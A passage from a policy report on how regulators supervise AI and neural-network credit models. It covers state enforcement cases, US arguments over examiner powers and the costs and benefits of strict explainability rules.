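State authorities have examined credit algorithms too. After customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. It reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by the issuing bank. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts' attorney general, including that it had not tested its AI models for harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants and had given some people inaccurate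 reasons for refusal.

In all of these cases, the authorities examined who received credit, at what price and with what explanation. The cases show that using an opaque model does not protect a lender from scrutiny, but they provide very little evidence about whether supervisors trust such models to set provisions and capital. Errors there harm the bank itself, and nobody outside it is likely to complain.

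### Whether the US approach is too loose

Some critics want Congress or the agencies to tighten supervision. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request mainly concerned cyberattacks, but the policies also affect credit models. If examiners cannot criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance and must meet a stricter standard to criticise unsafe practices, they may have to wait for substantial losses before acting.

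State attorneys general have made a broader complaint. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they want Congress to do the opposite of federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI from their guidance in 2026. The writer in American Banker thinks the exclusion also creates a risk for banks. Examiners will still ask what a bank's testing, monitoring and effective challenge consist of, but the agencies have not told banks what a good answer would be.

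Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, replies in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use without new rules. He has a point about PD networks, which the guidance covers and examiners can test against defaults like any other model. Laws against discrimination and laws requiring lenders to explain refusals also apply, whatever the guidance contains.

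The reply is less convincing for opaque models than for readable ones. The agencies let the bank decide which groups to test, which challenger to build and how large an error must be before the bank acts on it. An examiner who disagrees with those choices can check a scorecard directly, but has to ask the bank for further tests if the model is a neural network. A bank that faces no criticism for departing from the guidance has less reason to agree to expensive tests.

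In a July 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve suggested adjusting supervision to risk, with a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). This could help supervision of credit models if examiners spent the time they saved on higher-risk systems, such as models that decide who gets a mortgage. In an earlier speech, quoted by The Daily Record, she said that the agencies should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

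### Whether strict rules keep out better models

The opposite criticism is that demanding supervisors delay or prevent improvements. Going by the trade credit figures, a lender with €100 million of loans that could have earned an extra 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points a year would give up €112,500 to €150,000 if approval took nine months. For a bank with €10 billion of such loans, the cost would be €11 million to €15 million. Borrowers also lose if the lender wrongly refuses people under the old model whom it would have approved under the better one.

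A fixed requirement also costs small lenders proportionally more. If explaining and documenting a network takes five specialists a year, a large bank can easily absorb the expense, but a small one may keep its old scorecard or buy a vendor's model, which it will understand even less than a network it built itself. Strict rules could therefore lead some banks to use models that are harder for them to check.

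Supporters of strict rules can reply that those figures come from a single simulation, whose pricing may have exaggerated the network's benefit. If the gain is small, the lender loses little by waiting. Neither of the ECB's expectations forbids the network, and a bank should find it easy to show that a large gain justifies the complexity. The delay may also save more than it costs. In the earlier example, a fault led a lender to approve 100 extra people a day, at a cost of £50,000 each day. A review that caught the fault before launch would be worth more than a year of extra income on a medium-sized portfolio.

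This defence does not justify requiring a bank to fully understand its model. Such a rule would exclude a network even if it had passed every test and predicted far better than any readable model. It also would not guarantee good PDs, because a bank can fully understand a scorecard that is wrong about a quarter of its customers. The conditional waiver proposed in the Financial Stability Institute's paper was meant for networks that perform well but cannot be fully understood, but no supervisor has publicly adopted it.
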